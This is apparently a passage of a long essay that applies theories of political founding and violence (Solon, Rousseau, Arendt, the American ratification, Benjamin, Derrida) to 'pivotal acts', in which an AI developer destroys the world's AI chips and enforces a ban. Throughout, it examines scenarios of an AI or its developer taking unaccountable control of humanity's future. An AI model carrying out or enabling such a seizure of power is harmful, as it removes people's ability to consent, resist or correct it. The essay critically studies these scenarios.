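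Arbital suggests that one person might look at the result and answer only "proceed" or "stop", perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is "stop", so that no other information gets out. Another suggestion is to let the AI work out what the project's contributors would want and give them a yes-or-no vote on its result for humanity. If they said no, the AI would try again, leaving out those parts of people's wishes that would ignore everyone else if they had the power. If they said no again, it would shut down. The fear is that most of humanity might turn out to want something monstrous, such as a world where it is legal to own artificial people as slaves. That fear is reasonable, but the remedy gives the founders a veto that nobody else has.

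Everyone else could reject the result only through the AI's model of them. Yudkowsky's own essay contains a good argument against this. He writes that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles it, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thinks the rule is different for a superintelligence, because people are bad at guessing what others would want and too fond of interfering. But humans would decide to switch the AI on and would tell Fred that it knew what he really wanted, so the rule about politicians seems to apply to them.

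The developer would have to keep the peace until this second AI was ready. The AI could then keep the peace itself, and it would both decide what people wanted and enforce it.

### Two founders who did not rule

Some founders have not gone on to rule. In 594 BC Athens was close to civil war, and poor farmers who could not repay their debts could be enslaved. Both sides agreed to make Solon chief magistrate and mediator, with authority to rewrite the laws. He cancelled debts and banned loans in which borrowers pledged themselves as security. People urged him to become tyrant, but he refused and left Athens for ten years.

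According to Herodotus, the Athenians had sworn to keep Solon's laws for those ten years, and he went abroad so that nobody could make him repeal any of them. Plutarch, writing centuries later, says the laws were to last a hundred years, and that before Solon left, visitors came to him every day to ask what a clause meant or to suggest an improvement. Once he was gone, the Athenians had to interpret the laws themselves.

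Within five years of Solon's departure, quarrels kept Athens from choosing a chief magistrate. In about 561 BC Peisistratus seized power as tyrant, although he kept most of Solon's laws. The Athenians later drove out his son, with Spartan help, and reformed the constitution. Solon's absence was a tolerable risk because Athens could survive a tyrant and try again, but nobody could try again if a developer walked away and somebody then built an AI that killed everyone.

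Rousseau made the separation between founding and ruling a principle. In *The Social Contract* (1762), the lawgiver drafts a people's laws but has no office under them and no right to enact them. Rousseau feared that anyone who commanded both the laws and the people would make laws to serve his own passions. He cites the decemvirs, ten men Rome appointed in 451 BC to write its laws. Their successors refused to leave office. Rousseau says the lawgiver has "an authority that is no authority", because he cannot use force and has to persuade people who may not yet understand him.

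Parts of the chapter sound like coherent extrapolated volition. Rousseau says that discovering the best laws would take a superior intelligence that saw all human passions and felt none of them. He adds that a people always wants its own good but does not always see it. Yet he insists on a vote, because nobody can be sure that a proposal matches the general will until the people have voted on it freely. An AI that inferred what people wanted and acted on it would skip this vote.

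Rousseau's model lawgiver was Lycurgus, who gave up the throne of Sparta before giving it laws. In Plutarch's version of the legend, Lycurgus made the Spartans swear to change none of his laws until he came back from Delphi, and then starved himself to death so that he would never return. His laws shaped Sparta for centuries after he had given up all his power.

### Handing over while still enforcing

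Solon could leave because the Athenians enforced his laws themselves. He had let any citizen prosecute on behalf of someone who had been wronged. The developer would have nobody to take over enforcement. If it destroyed its means of enforcement, such as a device that burned chips, rival projects would start again. If it kept them, it could block any decision it disliked, so the new process would have only as much authority as the developer allowed. If it gave them to the new process, it would have chosen which institution became the most powerful on Earth.

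Soares does not really address this. He writes of stabilising the situation and then handing the question over, as if the first job would be finished before the second began. But someone would have to keep the situation stable while people considered the question, possibly for centuries.

One way to reduce the problem is to separate ending the danger from deciding the future. A participant in the 2026 discussion of pausing suggested giving a large group of roughly human-level AIs the narrow task of preventing war and stopping anyone from building superintelligence. Countries would decide everything else. No country could switch the AIs off alone, but all the major powers together might be able to. The proposal also included default dates in case humanity never moved on. Work on smarter AI might resume after 100 years, and the first ship to settle another star might leave after 200 years unless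 80 percent of people voted against it.

This scheme is better than one in which the developer holds all the power, because someone else could end the enforcement and the enforcers would have a limited task. But if the AIs went beyond that task, people would be too weak to stop them. Whoever wrote the scheme would also have settled many constitutional questions, deciding for example that China, but not Kenya, had a say in ending the halt, and that slightly more than a fifth of voters could send the ship.

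### Is choosing the successor a founding?

A developer that chose who takes part in the new process, how they decide and who can overrule them would be making a constitution, even if it left people free to decide how to live. Soares could say that the developer would be choosing only a procedure, but constitutions consist largely of procedures. The Third Estate risked a confrontation with the king over how the orders would vote, and the Weimar Republic suffered badly from a rule about who could dissolve parliament.

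A commissarial dictator also knows whom to return power to, because someone lent it to him. The developer would have no lender to return its veto to, so it would have to choose the recipient. I think that handover would itself be a founding decision, even if the developer were completely sincere and then retired.

A developer that switched on coherent extrapolated volition would found the most, because no living person could revise the result. One that guarded a long reflection would found less, because it would leave most questions open, but people would have to discuss them under its protection and on its terms.

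The developer would do the least to found a new political order if it gave control of the enforcement to existing governments and let them and their voters decide what came next, including whether to keep the ban. Its role would then be close to the one Sieyès gave to whoever calls the nation together. But dictators would speak for their subjects, and governments might lift the ban too early, bringing back the danger the developer acted to prevent. If the developer kept a veto to prevent that, it would still be the final authority on AI.

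## The American founding and Arendt's distinction between power and violence

A developer that gave its control over AI to existing governments would be relying on people's habit of acting together through those governments, a habit it had not created. The political theorist Hannah Arendt thought that force can never produce such a habit, and that people produce it by making promises to one another and keeping them. She believed that the Americans had founded their republic this way, while the French revolutionaries tried to found theirs on the will of a nation that had no organised existence.

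### Power and violence

In *On Violence*, Arendt (1969) considered it a serious mistake to treat violence as the most blatant form of power, as political writers of the left and right have often done. If power meant getting people to obey, she pointed out, nobody could have more of it than a man with a gun.

Arendt reserved the word "power" for people's ability to act together. It belongs to a group and disappears when the group breaks up. A prime minister is "in power" only because many people let her act in their name. Violence depends on tools, so up to a point it doesn't need many people, and one gunman can make everyone in a bank lie on the floor. Authority differs from both, because people who have it are obeyed without forcing or persuading anyone. A father can lose it by beating his child or by arguing with him.

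Arendt's main evidence came from revolutions. Governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, so if weapons decided the outcome, hardly any revolution would succeed. But a government can use its weapons only while soldiers are willing to fire them. When the soldiers stop obeying, the weapons change hands, as they did within hours in Hungary in 1956. She argued similarly that slave masters, though outnumbered by their slaves, kept them down mainly by standing together.

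Arendt thought that violence could defeat power. She expected that Gandhi's non-violent campaign would have ended in massacre if he had faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. But those who win by violence get only obedience, and must keep forcing it. This is why a foreign conqueror soon looks for local collaborators. She concluded that violence can destroy power but "is utterly incapable of creating it".

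Arendt's claim that violence cannot create power is partly true by definition, because she does not count obedience at gunpoint as power. Her claim that nobody has ever governed by violence alone, because somebody has to carry the guns, could turn out false. The historical record supports it well, but it depends on weapons needing people to use them.

### How the Americans avoided the circle

Sieyès had escaped the circle of founding by letting the nation's will authorise the constitution. Arendt, in *On Revolution* (1963), objected that a will can change overnight, so a state founded on it is built on quicksand. Such a state is also vulnerable to someone who claims to embody the nation's will, as Napoleon did.

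Arendt thought the Americans avoided this because their people were already organised. When the colonies broke with the king, they lost their governors but kept their assemblies, counties and towns. These bodies chose the delegates who wrote the state constitutions, so the delegates could say exactly who had authorised them. She suspected that even keen supporters of a strong national government wanted to keep the states partly because abolishing them would have destroyed the source of their own authority.

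She traces the habit back to 1620, when 41 men on the *Mayflower* signed an agreement to form a "civil Body Politick" and obey the laws they made together. They were about to land outside the territory their patent covered, and some passengers said that nobody there would have the right to command them. Arendt argues that people who exchange promises as equals gain power because each can now count on the rest, whereas people who consent to a ruler give up power and remain as isolated as before.

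Arendt understates how much these settlers borrowed. She says the early colonial covenants did not mention a king. This is true of the Fundamental Orders, which three Connecticut towns adopted in 1639, but the men of the *Mayflower* called themselves loyal subjects of King James. They made their promises within an existing political order, though a distant one. Elsewhere in the book she grants that royal charters had added authority to the colonists' power, and that replacing this authority was the hardest part of their revolution.

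The founders looked for a replacement in God and in self-evident truth, but Arendt thought neither was adequate. She noticed that Jefferson wrote "We hold these truths to be self-evident", although nobody has to hold that two and two make four. His phrase "we hold" implies that human equality needs people to agree on it.

On Arendt's account, the founding supplied its own authority. Every beginning is arbitrary, since nothing before it makes it necessary, but the way people begin sets a principle for those who join them later. The American principle was mutual promise and common deliberation, and later generations could renew it by amending the Constitution in the same way. She contrasts this with the old idea that a republic, like a building, needs a single architect, who would have to use force on people as a builder does on materials. A developer that privately designed institutions for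 the whole world would be an architect of this kind, however good the design.

### An illegal convention

Arendt's account makes the American founders look more orderly than they were. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, allowed changes only if Congress agreed and every state legislature confirmed them. In February 1787, after a revolt by indebted farmers in Massachusetts had frightened many politicians, Congress endorsed a convention in Philadelphia for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. The delegates met in secret for nearly four months. They threw the Articles "onto the trash heap", in the words of RAND's *Must All Join?*, and wrote a new constitution. Under its last article, it would take effect among the ratifying states once special conventions in nine of the thirteen had approved it.

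In *The Founding Revisited* (2011), a review of Pauline Maier's history of ratification, Klarman considers the convention illegal because the Articles required both a proposal from Congress and unanimity. The Tenth Amendment Center's *Why the Framers Thought Ratification by Only Nine States Was Sufficient* (2022) defends the delegates, arguing that Virginia, not Congress, called the convention and that the states gave their delegates enough authority to recommend a new constitution. This argument is stronger for some states than for others. Massachusetts and New York had repeated Congress's restriction in their delegates' instructions, and Delaware had forbidden its delegates to give up each state's equal vote. Even delegates with the broadest instructions had no right to lower the number of states required for ratification from thirteen to nine.

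James Madison, who did more than anyone else to bring the convention about, offered a better defence in *Federalist* No. 40. He argued that a whole people cannot spontaneously act together, so somebody has to start with "informal and unauthorized propositions". He said the proposed constitution would have no force until the people approved it. He also thought it absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve.

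The ratification votes were often close. Delaware, New Jersey and Georgia ratified unanimously, but Massachusetts ratified by 187 votes to 168, New Hampshire by 57 to 47, Virginia by 89 to 79 and New York by 30 to 27. Klarman also describes hard tactics. In Pennsylvania, supporters forcibly rounded up opposing legislators to make a quorum, and friendly publishers printed the convention's debates as if nobody had spoken against the Constitution. New York's voters had elected a convention with a solid majority of opponents, some of whom may have changed sides because New York City was threatening to secede from the state.

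Supporters also made concessions. The Massachusetts convention debated the text paragraph by paragraph for four weeks, then ratified it and recommended later amendments. Opponents there accepted defeat more easily than those in Pennsylvania because they felt the other side had heard them. Madison won his seat in the first Congress largely by promising to support a bill of rights, and he then pushed one through.

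Rhode Island sent no delegates to the Philadelphia convention. In March 1788 its legislature put the Constitution to the town meetings, which rejected it by about 2,700 votes to 240, although most supporters in Providence and Newport boycotted the vote. The legislature then repeatedly refused to call a ratifying convention. The new government started work in 1789 with eleven states, and North Carolina, which had at first declined to ratify, joined that November. In May 1790 the Senate passed a bill to cut off trade with Rhode Island, and Providence talked of leaving the state. On 29 May a state convention ratified the Constitution by 34 votes to 32.

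Arendt is wrong to write that nobody seriously questioned the framers' right to make a constitution. In Virginia's ratifying convention Patrick Henry, a hero of the Revolution, demanded to know who had authorised the framers to write "We, the people" instead of "We, the states". Her broader point about organised bodies holds up better. Although the framers bypassed the state legislatures as judges of the document, the legislatures called the ratifying conventions, and voters in existing towns and counties chose the members.

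Rhode Island fits Arendt's theory less comfortably. She calls "All against One" the extreme form of power, which describes twelve states threatening the smallest reasonably well. She admits that a majority unrestrained by a constitution can crush dissent without violence. So power in her sense can also coerce people, and an act is not fair just because many people join in it.

### Can later approval cure an illegal act?

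The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, in his series *We the People*, accepts that the Constitution began illegally but argues that what followed made it legitimate. In his account, Americans usually leave politics to politicians, but occasionally a movement asks them to change their basic law and they give the question sustained attention. The movement must make a definite proposal, let its opponents fight back, and keep winning broad support until the opponents accept that they have lost. In 1787 and 1788 the framers had to win the cooperation of one existing institution after another, any of which could refuse, and some did. Congress had to forward their document, legislatures had to call conventions, voters had to choose the members, and the conventions had to ratify it.

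Ackerman finds the same pattern in the amendments after the Civil War and in the New Deal of the 1930s. The post-war case is hard to reconcile with his theory, because Congress made most of the defeated southern states ratify the Fourteenth Amendment before it would readmit them. Barnett, another constitutional scholar, calls Ackerman's history deeply insightful but objects to the idea that "so-called 'popular sovereignty'" can amend the Constitution outside its own procedure. One difficulty is that someone must decide when the people have spoken, and the winning side usually makes that decision.

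The argument is more convincing for the founding than for the later cases, for a reason that matters for pivotal acts. The framers broke the law by making a proposal. Nobody had to obey it until the conventions voted, and it would not have taken effect if five states had refused. The public deliberated before the new order existed and decided whether to establish it.

A pivotal act would reverse this order. The chips would already be gone by the time people began to debate it, and a vote against the act would not restore the previous situation, just as a "no" in Bonaparte's plebiscite would not have. A developer could follow the framers only by making an unauthorised proposal, such as a draft agreement to halt dangerous AI projects, and waiting for an answer. Ackerman's argument would not count against that. People who favour a pivotal act would say that there is no time to wait, but if they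 are right, they cannot use his argument to justify the act.

### Who signed the Declaration?

Patrick Henry's question applies even more sharply to the Declaration of Independence. Its signers wrote in the name and by the authority of "the good People of these Colonies". But in early July 1776 the colonists were still British subjects in thirteen separate colonies, and no independent American people existed to authorise them.

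The French philosopher Jacques Derrida took up this puzzle in a 1976 lecture, using the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between statements that describe something and those that do something, such as "I promise". The Declaration proclaims that the colonies "are, and of Right ought to be" free. If they were already free, the signers were only reporting a fact. If the signing made them free, the signers did not yet represent a free people when they signed. Derrida thought that the text has to do both at once and that nobody can settle which it is doing. Critical Legal Thinking's *Declarations of Independence* (2013) quotes his summary, "The signature invents the signer". The people give their representatives the right to sign only after the representatives have signed.

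Arendt therefore stresses "we hold", the promise, while Derrida stresses "we", the community that the promise seems to need beforehand, as the Hannah Arendt Center's *Arendt on the Declaration of Independence* (2013) explains. The comparison comes from the political theorist Honig's *Declarations of Independence* (1991), which argues that Arendt wanted a pure act of promising and too easily dismissed the appeals to God and self-evident truth as leftovers from an older way of thinking. Derrida saw that founders need some such appeal but cannot justify it. Honig still agrees with Arendt that people should respond by treating the founding as unfinished and continuing to amend it, so that its authority comes partly from those who argue with it.

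*Re-Reading the Declaration of Independence as Perlocutionary Performative* replies to Derrida with another of Austin's terms, the *perlocutionary* act, which is something a speaker brings about in listeners, such as convincing or alarming them. On this reading, the Declaration could help create a people through its effect on the colonists who heard it. This makes Derrida's puzzle much less mysterious. The signers made a claim that was premature in July 1776, and it became true because enough colonists fought, paid and voted as if it were. If the colonists had ignored it, the claim would have remained false and the 56 signers would have been traitors.

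Like the signers of 1776, a developer that acted "for humanity" would be speaking in the name of a people that does not yet exist. But the signers needed the colonists' support to succeed, and by the definition of a pivotal act the developer would not need humanity's.

### Those who made no promise

The political theorist Frost warns in *Declarations of Independence as Proto-legal Performatives* that stories about founding by speech can hide the violence of a founding, because founders always speak against or upon something already there. In America, that included other people. The census of 1790 counted almost 700,000 slaves in a population of 3.9 million. They had no voice in ratification, yet the Constitution counted three-fifths of them when it allotted seats in Congress, which gave their masters extra influence. Nearly every state denied women the vote. The Declaration calls Native people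 "merciless Indian Savages".

Arendt's own examples illustrate the problem. She writes that the settlers of Connecticut made their Fundamental Orders in an "uncharted wilderness", and that colonial bodies grew through "neither expansion nor conquest" but by combining. The three towns that adopted the Orders had declared war in May 1637 on the Pequot, whose homeland was in what is now eastern Connecticut. Soldiers from the towns and their Native allies burned a fortified village at Mystic and killed several hundred people, many of them women and children. A 1638 treaty divided the survivors among other nations and forbade them to call themselves Pequot. The towns adopted the Fundamental Orders four months later.

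The townsmen's promises to one another were probably sincere, and they created power in Arendt's sense. The townsmen then used some of that power to destroy another people's power. Arendt's remark about slavery has the same implication, because masters who stand together have power among themselves and use violence on everyone they own. So her distinction explains how a group holds together, but it explains very little about what the group does to outsiders. A dozen engineers bound by solemn promises could also have power in this sense, but it would give them no claim on anybody else.

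Her defenders can answer that excluded people later used the founders' own principle against the exclusion. In 1848 a women's rights convention at Seneca Falls rewrote the Declaration to read "all men and women are created equal". This is the kind of amendment Honig has in mind, and it is a good answer for people who wanted to join, but a poor one for Native nations that wanted to keep their land and govern themselves. When Congress made all Native Americans citizens in 1924, some of the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, refused citizenship because they already had a country. People who wanted no part in a developer's new order would be in a similar position, and they would have nowhere outside it to go.

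### A ruler who needs no helpers

Arendt calls "One against All" the extreme form of violence, and adds that even a tyrant who rules against everybody needs helpers. That need protects people more than most constitutions do, because helpers can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners who had detained President Gorbachev ordered an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed.

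Arendt thought only robot soldiers could end the advantage that power has always had over violence, because they would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. In *Reflections on Violence*, an earlier version of the argument, Arendt (1969) quotes a prediction that robot soldiers would replace human ones "within a very few years" and mentions biological weapons that small groups could use to upset the balance between great powers. The timing was wrong by decades, but she had identified the assumption on which her theory depends, that rulers need other people to carry out violence.

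A developer whose AI could carry out a pivotal act, repair its own machines and defeat every army would remove the limit Arendt relied on. It would still need engineers to train the AI and other companies to supply chips and electricity. All of these people could refuse, but only before the act, and only if they knew what the AI was for, which the developer could keep secret even from its own staff. The check that soldiers and clerks have provided throughout a tyrant's rule would shrink to, at most, a few hundred employees over a few months.

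The AI could itself count as a helper, and its refusal of a monstrous order would be a safeguard. But soldiers often refuse because the people in front of them are neighbours who can plead with them, and because they have to live among those neighbours afterwards. An AI might have good values but neither of these reasons to refuse, and people would have no way to make it depend on them.

Billions of people might be glad of the act, so it would not have to be One against All in spirit. Arendt describes a few students breaking up a lecture while the majority looks on, and argues that the onlookers are the students' allies because they could easily have stopped them. The same argument would apply to people who did nothing while a developer destroyed the world's chips only if they could have intervened. If nobody could resist the developer, people's inaction would not show whether they supported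 it.

Arendt's distinction between justification and legitimacy gives the developer a partial defence. Legitimacy rests on how a group came together, while justification rests on a future purpose. She argues that violence can be justified but never legitimate, and that its justification weakens as the purpose moves further into the future. Self-defence is the clearest case of justified violence because the danger is present. By this standard, a developer should point to a rival project that is about to kill everyone, rather than to how good the world will be in a billion years, which is how Arbital defines a pivotal act. Even then, the developer would have justified only a single violent act, not the years of enforcement afterwards.

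Those years could also produce something close to what Arendt calls rule by Nobody, her term for bureaucracy. She thought it might be the most tyrannical government of all because nobody is left to answer for what it does. A device that kept destroying chips after its makers had died would be a purer case than a bureaucracy, whose officials can at least quit or leak documents.

### Could assemblies formed afterwards have power?

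On Arendt's account, the act could not itself create power. People might still create some afterwards, and they would probably start from a better position than the survivors of a terror regime. She thought terror works by isolating people until nobody dares to organise. A developer that attacked only chips would leave standing the parliaments, unions and town councils whose members could still make promises to one another.

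West Germany is an encouraging example. It casts doubt on the English republican James Harrington's claim, which Arendt quotes with approval, that no commonwealth born crooked ever became straight. In 1948 the American, British and French military governors told German state leaders to have a constitution written. The state parliaments chose 65 delegates, who wrote the Basic Law. The governors approved it, and it came into force in May 1949 after two-thirds of the states had ratified it. Bavaria voted against it but agreed to be bound if the others accepted it. The Basic Law was written under foreign occupation and adopted without a referendum, yet most Germans came to regard it as their own.

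Arendt could fairly reply that the tanks did not create this. They removed a regime that had destroyed all other power, and then Germans acted together through elected state parliaments that already existed. If that is right, anyone convening an assembly after a pivotal act should build on parliaments and councils that people already use rather than invent a body to represent humanity directly.

The occupiers also needed the Germans' cooperation, whereas a developer might not need anyone's. They wanted a functioning economy and, before long, an ally against the Soviet Union, and their own voters wanted the soldiers home. West Germans could use these needs to bargain, and the occupation ended in 1955. An assembly under a developer that needed no help would have little to bargain with. Its members could make and keep promises about taxes, schools or trade, and could have as much power on those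 subjects as any parliament, but they would have no such power on AI while the developer could overrule them.

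## The general strike in Benjamin's essay on violence

Arendt thought that violence can destroy power but never create it. Almost fifty years earlier, her friend Walter Benjamin, a German critic and philosopher, had argued in *Critique of Violence* (1921, English translation 1978) that violence founds every legal order and that the order then needs more violence to survive. People who carried out a pivotal act would probably want to be an exception to this, since someone who only destroys computers does not seem to be founding anything.

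### The strike of March 1920

On 13 March 1920 a naval brigade and units of the Free Corps seized the government district of Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing civil servant, chancellor. Much of the army refused to defend the elected government, which fled and called a general strike. About twelve million people stopped work. Berlin lost its water, gas and electricity, many officials ignored Kapp's orders, and the coup collapsed within five days.

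The unions had just rescued the government, but they kept the strike going for several more days to win concessions from it, including a say in choosing ministers. In the Ruhr, armed workers took over several cities. The government sent in the army and the Free Corps, including units that had backed the coup, and these troops killed hundreds of workers.

*Politically Red* (2023) recounts that Benjamin had moved back to Berlin that year. His essay never mentions the coup, but its most important example is the general strike. According to Van de Weg's *Benjamin's State of Exception* (2004), the editor who had commissioned the essay rejected it as too long and too difficult, and Benjamin's friend Gershom Scholem thought it looked out of place in the social science journal that eventually printed it.

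### Why a government fears strikers

People usually judge violence by asking whether it serves a good end. Benjamin associates this habit with natural law, the tradition that derives law from nature or reason. Lawyers who recognise only enacted law instead trust that permitted means will lead to just results. Benjamin thinks both assume too easily that just ends and justified means go together. He therefore sets ends aside and asks what violence does to the legal order, whatever the people who use it want.

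This is a useful question to ask about pivotal acts, because Arbital's definition considers only ends.

Modern states forbid nearly all private violence. Benjamin suggests they do so because any violence outside the law threatens the law merely by existing. If states objected to private violence only because it helps people do illegal things, they would need to forbid it only for illegal purposes. Benjamin's first piece of evidence is the "great" criminal, whom the public secretly admires even when his aims are repellent. Unlike an ordinary thief, who still hopes the police will protect his own property, the great criminal acts as if the law had no claim on him, and Benjamin sees in this a threat to declare a new law.

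In *Force of Law*, Derrida (1992) gives the modern example of Jacques Vergès, a French lawyer who defended clients by denying that the court had any right to try them. Derrida adds that a state can tolerate crime even on the scale of the Mafia, as long as the criminals only want some particular gain, but that it fears people who claim a right to make law. Public admiration is rather weak evidence, since people may like a famous robber for his nerve or because they hate banks.

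Benjamin says that organised workers are probably the only people, apart from the state, with a legal right to use violence. He accepts that workers who simply walk away from an employer are not being violent. But most strikers offer to come back if the employer meets their demands, and he counts this as violence because it is a form of extortion. A government can tolerate it in one factory. When workers in every industry stop at once, they say they are using their right to strike, and the government replies that it never meant the right to cover this and takes emergency measures.

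Benjamin attributes that reaction to a general strike's power to "found and modify legal conditions". Economic damage does not explain it, since governments put up with costly strikes in single industries. In 1920 the unions brought down one government in five days and could then bargain with another over its choice of ministers. A developer that destroyed the world's AI chips would probably frighten governments for the same reason. They would worry more about what the developer might forbid next than about the financial loss, though the chips would be worth a great deal.

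### How conquest becomes law

Benjamin finds the same lawmaking power in war. Soldiers begin by taking what they want, as robbers do. Yet the two sides hold a peace ceremony even in societies with hardly any constitution, and even when nobody could dislodge the victor. The ceremony turns his possession of the land into a rule, so a loser who comes back for his cattle is now a trespasser.

The peace usually gives the loser rights too, equal to the winner's in the odd sense that neither side may cross the new frontier. Benjamin compares this to the novelist Anatole France's joke that the law forbids rich and poor alike to spend the night under bridges. German readers in 1921 had a recent example in the Treaty of Versailles, which their government had signed under threat of invasion and which banned building tanks in Germany.

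If a developer destroyed the world's AI chips and then invited governments to sign an agreement never to replace them, the signing would be a peace ceremony of this kind. The agreement might be sensible, and it might bind the developer too. But a ban on building AI chips would affect the developer very differently from the other parties, because only the developer would still have a powerful AI.

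### Founding, preserving and the police

Conquest and revolution are law-founding violence. Law-preserving violence upholds an existing order, and Benjamin's examples are conscription and punishment. Conscription forces citizens to use violence for the state's purposes. Early legal systems imposed the death penalty even for theft, which seems grossly disproportionate. Benjamin concludes that its real purpose was to reaffirm the law's power over life and death, and he thinks a sensitive observer will notice "something rotten in the law" there.

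People who use violence to found law have to win, and people who use it to preserve law may not set themselves new ends. Benjamin thinks the police escape both limits. They enforce the law, but they also make rules of their own when they issue orders and intervene "for security reasons" where no clear law exists. He considers this worse in a democracy than under an absolute monarch, who at least openly holds the power both to make law and to carry it out. A team that kept rewriting its chip ban to close loopholes would be acting as police in this sense.

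The two kinds also depend on each other, which is why Benjamin describes legal history as a cycle. A new order comes to power by force and then uses force to suppress its enemies. This suppression gradually weakens the founding violence that the order still represents, until new forces, or ones it had earlier suppressed, overthrow it and found another order that will decay in turn. *Politically Red* applies this to the Social Democrats, who came to power through the revolution of November 1918 and then used the Free Corps against workers who wanted to take it further.

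Even a peaceful contract belongs to this system, because it entitles each party to use force if the other breaks it. Benjamin thinks non-violent agreement is possible in private life, where people settle disputes through courtesy, sympathy and trust, and among diplomats who resolve quarrels case by case without a treaty. But a treaty like the one Yudkowsky wants, which would halt AI and which allies would enforce by bombing a data centre, would not count as non-violent by Benjamin's standard.

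That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't help anyone choose between such a treaty and a device that a company built in secret. Benjamin condemns both as violent and gives few reasons to prefer one to the other.

### Sorel's two strikes

Benjamin hoped that people could break the cycle, and he took his best example from Georges Sorel, a French theorist of revolutionary trade unionism. Sorel distinguished two kinds of general strike. In the political strike, socialist politicians use the workers to capture the state. Sorel, whom Benjamin quotes, thought this only moved power "from the privileged to the privileged" and gave the workers new masters. In the proletarian strike, the workers mean to abolish the state. Sorel rejected any programme for what came next, and he was glad that the strike would leave no place for intellectuals who make a profession of thinking for the workers.

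Benjamin calls the political strike law-founding and violent, and the proletarian strike anarchist and non-violent. He considers the proletarian strike non-violent because the strikers are not bargaining and will return only to completely changed work that no state compels them to do. He allows that a modern economy may resemble an animal that goes berserk as soon as its tamer turns his back, but he insists on judging an action by its means, not its effects.

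This is hard to accept, because patients in a Berlin hospital without water would have suffered equally whether the strikers wanted new masters or none. Benjamin does not keep to the rule himself. He condemns striking doctors in several German cities for an unscrupulous use of violence, and it is hard to see what was violent about their strike apart from its effect on the sick.

The strike of 1920 also fits neither of Sorel's types. It began as a defence of the existing constitution, became a bid for influence over the government, and in the Ruhr turned into an uprising. Derrida doubts that anyone can separate the two types rigorously, and this case supports him.

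Derrida also remarks that a general strike no longer needs a crowd, because cutting the electricity in a few places or putting a few effective viruses into a well-chosen computer network would be enough. This resembles a pivotal act much more closely than anything Sorel imagined, but it lacks the voluntary mass participation that attracted him to the strike. A strike in 1920 worked because millions of people separately decided not to go to work, and any of them could have decided otherwise. A small team that shut down the world's AI chips would stop other people's work without asking them to join in.

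### Niobe and Korah

In the last part of the essay, Benjamin discusses the legend of Niobe, who boasted that she had more children than the goddess Leto. Leto's children, Apollo and Artemis, killed Niobe's children in response. No law had forbidden the boast. Benjamin says the gods' violence established a law much more than it punished the breach of one. The gods left Niobe alive, guilty and silent, as "a boundary stone on the frontier between men and gods".

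Benjamin calls this mythic violence. It displays somebody's power, and the rule appears only after a person has broken it. He says that all legal violence, including violence that preserves law, is fundamentally mythic. *Walter Benjamin's Zur Kritik der Gewalt* (Whittington, 2018) discusses a reading by the philosopher Judith Butler, who adds that Niobe comes to see herself as the only cause of her suffering, which hides the violence that made her guilty.

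Divine violence, by contrast, destroys existing law and founds none. Benjamin's example comes from the Book of Numbers, where the earth swallows Korah and his followers after they revolt against Moses. Benjamin says that God struck them without warning, threat or bloodshed, and that annihilating them also freed them from guilt.

The political theorist James Martel gives a clearer illustration in an interview with Brad Evans, *Walter Benjamin's "The Critique of Violence"* (2025). Numa, a legendary king of Rome, claimed that a goddess had given him the city's laws on golden tablets. This was mythic violence, because he invented a divine authority for his own rules. It would have been divine violence if the goddess had really appeared, smashed the tablets and left without a word.

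Korah is a much worse example than Martel's goddess. In the biblical story, Moses gives plenty of warning: he announces a test for the following morning and tells the people to stand back from the rebels' tents. Afterwards the priests hammer the rebels' bronze censers into a covering for the altar, to remind everyone that only Aaron's descendants may burn incense there. So the story ends with a boundary marker and a rule about who holds office, much as Niobe's does. If even God's violence leaves a law behind in Benjamin's chosen case, human violence is unlikely to avoid doing the same.

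Benjamin thinks revolutionary violence may be possible in a pure form, but he does not give people permission to attempt it. He writes that only mythic violence is recognisable with certainty, because the power of divine violence to remove guilt "is not visible to men". People can see that someone has destroyed a government, but not whether the act removed injustice or merely let another ruler take over. He considers it both less possible and less urgent for humans to decide when pure violence has occurred.

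Benjamin treats the commandment against killing as a guideline that people must wrestle with alone, and in exceptional cases they may have to take responsibility for ignoring it. They get no confirmation afterwards that they were right. Someone who carried out a pivotal act could perhaps accept this responsibility, but could not claim authority over anyone else because of it.

### Derrida, Honneth and Agamben

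Derrida argues that Benjamin's first distinction, between founding law and preserving it, undermines itself. Founders want their law to last, so the founding already contains a promise to repeat and protect it. A constitution that nobody would ever apply again would not be a constitution. Police and judges also found the law again each time they extend it to a new case. Derrida concludes that no act has ever purely founded or purely preserved law.

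He also describes how a founding acquires its justification. Revolutionaries defend their violence by appealing to a law that does not exist yet. If they succeed, people later assess the violence with the help of judges trained and histories written under the new order, so they naturally find it legitimate. Sometimes nobody knows for generations whether a founding has succeeded. Derrida had found a similar circularity in the American Declaration of Independence, and a developer could easily create one if its AI went on to advise people about whether the pivotal act had been right.

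His most serious objection, which he presented in 1990 at a conference on Nazism and the Holocaust, concerns divine violence. Benjamin's idea of a violence that annihilates without spilling blood and purifies its victims made him think of the gas chambers. He fears that the essay leaves people free to interpret the Holocaust as an incomprehensible act of God's just anger. He does not accuse Benjamin, who was Jewish and killed himself in 1940 while fleeing the Nazis, of anything like approval of the genocide.

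Van de Weg replies that Derrida misreads the essay by supposing that Benjamin wanted to separate pure violence from law, when Benjamin was showing, with some irony, that nobody can. She also thinks that the subject of the conference distorted Derrida's reading. She may be right about Benjamin's intentions, but Derrida's warning does not depend on them. Benjamin says that people cannot recognise divine violence, so nobody can prove that a murder was an instance of it or rule out that it was. A theory of justified destruction ought to exclude the worst cases more firmly. The absence of blood is not evidence of innocence either, since a pivotal act that destroyed only hardware could still kill patients whose hospitals relied on it.

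The German philosopher Axel Honneth has different complaints, which Whittington quotes at length. Honneth thinks Benjamin wanted a politics free of all human purposes, and in that sense religious. He finds Benjamin's attack on parliaments uncomfortably close to Schmitt's. He also doubts that Benjamin could base a general theory of the police on what were probably vivid reports of abuses in his own time.

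Whittington answers that those abuses were hardly exceptional. Free Corps soldiers had murdered the socialist leaders Rosa Luxemburg and Karl Liebknecht in January 1919, and democracies have continued to commit similar abuses, including wrongful convictions in Britain and the prison at Guantanamo Bay. She also denies that Benjamin was trying to bring God back into politics. On her reading, he uses the commandment as a question that people must ask themselves before they act.

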